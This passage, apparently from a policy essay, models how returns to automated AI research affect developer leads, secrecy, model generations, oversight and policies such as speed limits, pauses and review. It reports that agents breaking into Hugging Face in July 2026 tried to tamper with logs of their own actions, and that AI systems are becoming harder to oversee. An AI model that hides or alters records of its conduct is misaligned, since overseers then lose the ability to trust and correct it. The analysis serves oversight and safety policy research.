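The third group of data concerns how much AI adds to research. Laboratories could publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, or test how well agents improve the training of real language models with the same budget as people. These results would be harder to inflate than lines of code, although someone would still have to decide which advances matter.

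The most useful evidence would come from a randomised trial in which some researchers get a newer model and others keep the previous one. Polls usually compare working with AI to working without it, but loop strength depends on how much each improvement in AI helps. For models one ECI point apart, the threshold is a gain of about 15% in research output. If researchers' output typically varies by half its average, a trial would need about 180 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of that size. Comparing models five points apart would be much easier, because the threshold is then a doubling of output. The trial would have to measure the output of whole teams, including the experiments they wait for.

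## Leads between developers and time to respond

Until laboratories publish such data, governments and rival developers have to plan for both low and high returns. The two cases differ most in how far a leading developer can pull ahead and how long others have to react.

### A six-month lead

Suppose two developers have equal hardware and follow the same growth equation, but never copy each other or share research. The leader fully automates its research in month 0, and the follower does so six months later from the same starting point. Each then takes 4.5 months to double its software quality for the first time. With A starting at 1, and d standing for β − λ, the law of motion has a simple solution:

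A^d = 1 + (2^d − 1) × t / 4.5

In these formulas, t is the number of months since a developer automated. If d is zero, A is 2^(t/4.5). The leader's advantage is its A divided by the follower's A, which equals the leader's A six months earlier. When λ is 0.8 and β is 1.0, d is 0.2. Five years after the leader automated, A^0.2 is 2.98 for the leader and 2.78 for the follower. Raising the ratio of these two values to the fifth power gives an advantage of 1.4.

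| Months since the leader automated | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 (r = 0.8) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r = 1.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 1.9 | 2.5 | About 150 |
| 60 | 1.4 | 2.5 | No value, since A becomes infinite in month 19 |

The follower is exactly six months behind in every column, but the amount of progress made in six months differs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 2.7-fold software improvement adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that estimate, a 2.5-fold advantage amounts to 6 points and a 1.4-fold advantage to only about 2. A 150-fold advantage would amount to 33 points, twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, if the estimate still held for advantages that large.

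### Copying, sharing and unequal hardware

The 150-fold figure depends heavily on the assumption that gains feed back into research immediately. If each research cycle takes three months, the leader is only 3.5 times ahead in month 18, though it is 18 times ahead by month 30. A ceiling on software improvement also limits the lead. If software can improve only 100-fold, the lead peaks at about 7 times under immediate feedback and falls to 1.3 times by month 24, because the leader has almost stopped improving while the follower is still catching up.

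When returns are high, a follower that copies the leader can still be far behind. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. If the follower could always copy what the leader had four months earlier, the leader would still be about 60 times ahead in month 18. A one-month lag would cut the lead to 6 times.

Sharing research can shrink the lead and speed up both developers. Suppose that in Burtsev's network model each developer's loop reproduces 0.7 of a small gain and passes 0.4 to the other developer. A gain they have in common is multiplied by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which puts the pair above the threshold of 1. A difference between them is multiplied by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so it shrinks toward zero.

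Hardware can matter more than a head start. If λ is 0.8, a follower with twice the leader's chips progresses 1.74 times as fast at any given level of software. It overtakes the leader in month 14 whether returns are low or high, and with low returns it is about five times ahead by year five. Low returns therefore erode a lead gained by starting early, but not one gained by owning more chips.

### From a lead to dominance

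Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, argues that a self-improving AI project would end up dominating all others, as people often assume, only if self-improvement is the fastest route to better AI. If a project could advance faster by selling its services and buying what it needs, its progress would depend on the wider economy. Dominance would also require the project to keep its algorithms secret, because a rival that could license them could assemble an equally good system whenever it was profitable.

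Hoffman models a project that divides its effort between improving its own software and earning money through trade to buy hardware. If software and hardware contribute equally to its intelligence, the project should spend half its effort on each, whatever hardware costs. If software contributes a third as much as hardware, it should spend only a quarter on software. Low returns to software would thus lead a project to spend more of its effort on trade.

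Outside money has the opposite effect, because it can buy chips but not the project's private algorithms. In the equal case, once borrowed funds make up more than half of the project's resources, the project puts all of its own effort into software. Investors already pay for most of what AI companies spend, so the companies may be closer to the secretive race than the basic model implies. The model is very simple, though, and assumes that a given amount of effort always produces the same amount of software improvement.

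It is unclear how long secrets would last. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought expects a lot of copying by default, since companies that sell access to a model let others train on its output. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once no humans held the important knowledge. This drop depends on how much research is automated, so it could slow copying even with low returns. Secrecy would matter less if, as Hanson thought, most useful insights come from a large community.

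A leader could also use a temporary software advantage to gain a more lasting one. Forethought suggests that a company with far better algorithms might attract enough investment to buy most of the world's AI chips, or lobby for favourable regulation. To outproduce the rest of the world, it would then need factories and machines as well. Starting with $1 trillion of them, it would have to double its stock every month for nine months to exceed the roughly $400 trillion elsewhere. Forethought initially thought such fast doubling unlikely, but a later note calls it more plausible after a software intelligence explosion.

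According to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, an intelligence explosion from software improvements alone would probably start in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. One that also needed better chip technology would involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed the whole industrial base might give China and the Gulf states a large role.

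### Model generations and oversight

Returns also determine how many models people can study before AI reaches a given level of capability. Suppose a developer completes a new model every three months while its software goes from a 32-fold to a 1,024-fold improvement.

| | New models along the way | Time | Improvement from one model to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | About 22 | 5.4 years | 12% to 25% |
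| r = 1 | About 9 | 2.3 years | 46% |
| r = 1.39 | About 3 | 9 months | 2.7-fold to 5-fold |

With 22 models, a developer that found a dangerous flaw in one could fix it and test the fix on an only slightly more capable successor. Ord warns that larger jumps per release would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. He also fears that a single misaligned AI could corrupt all of its successors. More generations do not remove that danger, but they give people more chances to notice it.

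Low returns give people more time to respond, but mostly after the first year. In the first year after automation, software improves 4.3-fold with an r of 0.8 and 5.2-fold with an r of 1.39. After two years, it has improved 14-fold and 109-fold, respectively. A law that took two years to write and enforce would come after substantial progress in either case, and low returns would mainly help with later laws.

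Human decisions do not speed up with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers could help, but people would still need time to understand their proposals and agree to them.

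Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems. Using AI to oversee AI is not yet reliable, and they report that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Anthropic says that securing and monitoring AI systems becomes more important if those systems can fully build their own successors. Automation itself causes this loss of expertise, so it could also happen with low returns, though there would be more years to train people and test other safeguards. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also speed up safety research, but Ord expects it to speed up capabilities more than safety work, deliberation within companies or society's ability to respond.

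### Dangers that remain at low returns

Larger training runs and more chips alone can produce dangerous capabilities. Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but they report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would deliver a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers.

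Technology outside AI could also advance very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that making a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to rise 1,000-fold, or 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Its conservative scenario assumes no software feedback loop and no growth in training compute, yet AI research effort still rises 10 million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

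That scenario assumes a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, which is optimistic if returns are low. On the path with an r of 0.8, software improves only about 3,000-fold in ten years. Multiplied by the scenario's 1,000-fold growth in the hardware that runs AI, this still gives a rise of about 3 million-fold. Without new hardware, the 3,000-fold gain would meet the lower requirement but not the higher one. Low returns would be much more reassuring if the supply of chips also stopped growing.

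Slower growth may also leave more developers near the frontier. In the two-developer example, the follower reaches any given capability six months after the leader, whatever the returns. By then, a leader with high returns might have far better systems for defending against misuse, rather than the slight advantage it would have with low returns. Chan and colleagues point out that the spread of capability can help preserve checks on power, since no single company or state can then easily outmanoeuvre the others. But more people could also use the technology to attack, and a defence against engineered viruses has to work against all of them.

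A loop that is too weak to reach the threshold today may reach it later. Chan and colleagues expect the gap to keep narrowing as AI takes over more research. Two researchers at METR (2026) think there are reasons to expect an acceleration to fizzle out, but that none is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The reproduction number could pass 1 with almost no visible effect at first. Suppose it has just reached 1.1, software doubles every 4.5 months, β is 1 and improvements take three months to feed back. In Burtsev's equations, a one-off gain of 1% would then take more than five years to grow to 2%. If AI kept taking over more of the work during those years, the feedback loop could be much stronger by the time anyone noticed.

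### Policies for either level of return

Reporting on research automation makes sense whether returns to AI research are high or low. Chan and colleagues say that existing rules either do not adequately cover AI companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what to report. They want companies to give governments and auditors much the same data that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, and to report incidents involving their internal AI systems. Such data could give early warning if returns are high. If returns are low, the data would show how much of AI's progress depends on chips, which governments can monitor more easily than algorithms.

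A single reassuring report would not be enough to rule out an explosion. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the growth equation.

Chan and colleagues make several other proposals that also do not depend on the returns to AI research, such as testing risky research agents on isolated networks, preparing emergency plans and funding medical defences against engineered viruses. Some of these take years to establish, so governments would need to start before they knew how large the returns would be.

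Speed limits, which both Ord and Chan and colleagues list among possible restrictions, would place little burden on developers if returns turned out to be low. Suppose a rule barred developers from more than doubling their software quality in three months. In the example with an r of 0.8, the rule would never apply, because even the first doubling takes 4.5 months. With an r of 1.39 and three-month cycles, it would start to apply by month 21. The rule would be hard to enforce, because regulators have no agreed measure of software quality and developers would have a strong reason to dispute whichever measure regulators chose.

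Pausing is a harder choice, because high returns make a pause more useful but also make the leader lose more of its advantage. If the leader in the two-developer example stopped for three months from month 12, with high returns and immediate feedback, it would be 2.5 times ahead in month 15 instead of 10.5 times. With low returns, a three-month stop before the end of year five would reduce its advantage only from 1.4 times to 1.2 times. A developer with high returns is therefore unlikely to stop for long unless it can verify that its rivals have stopped too. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing the tools for such verification in advance, but warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

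In Burtsev's basic model, limits on compute or staff change the pace of research but not the strength of the feedback loop. Requiring people to review AI-written improvements before the next model uses them could change both, if fewer improvements got through. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.2 when 90% of the potential feedback reaches the next system. If review reduced that share to 70%, the number would fall to 0.93. Review might weaken the loop much less if a laboratory could check AI's work quickly, and developers would be under pressure to find a way to do so.
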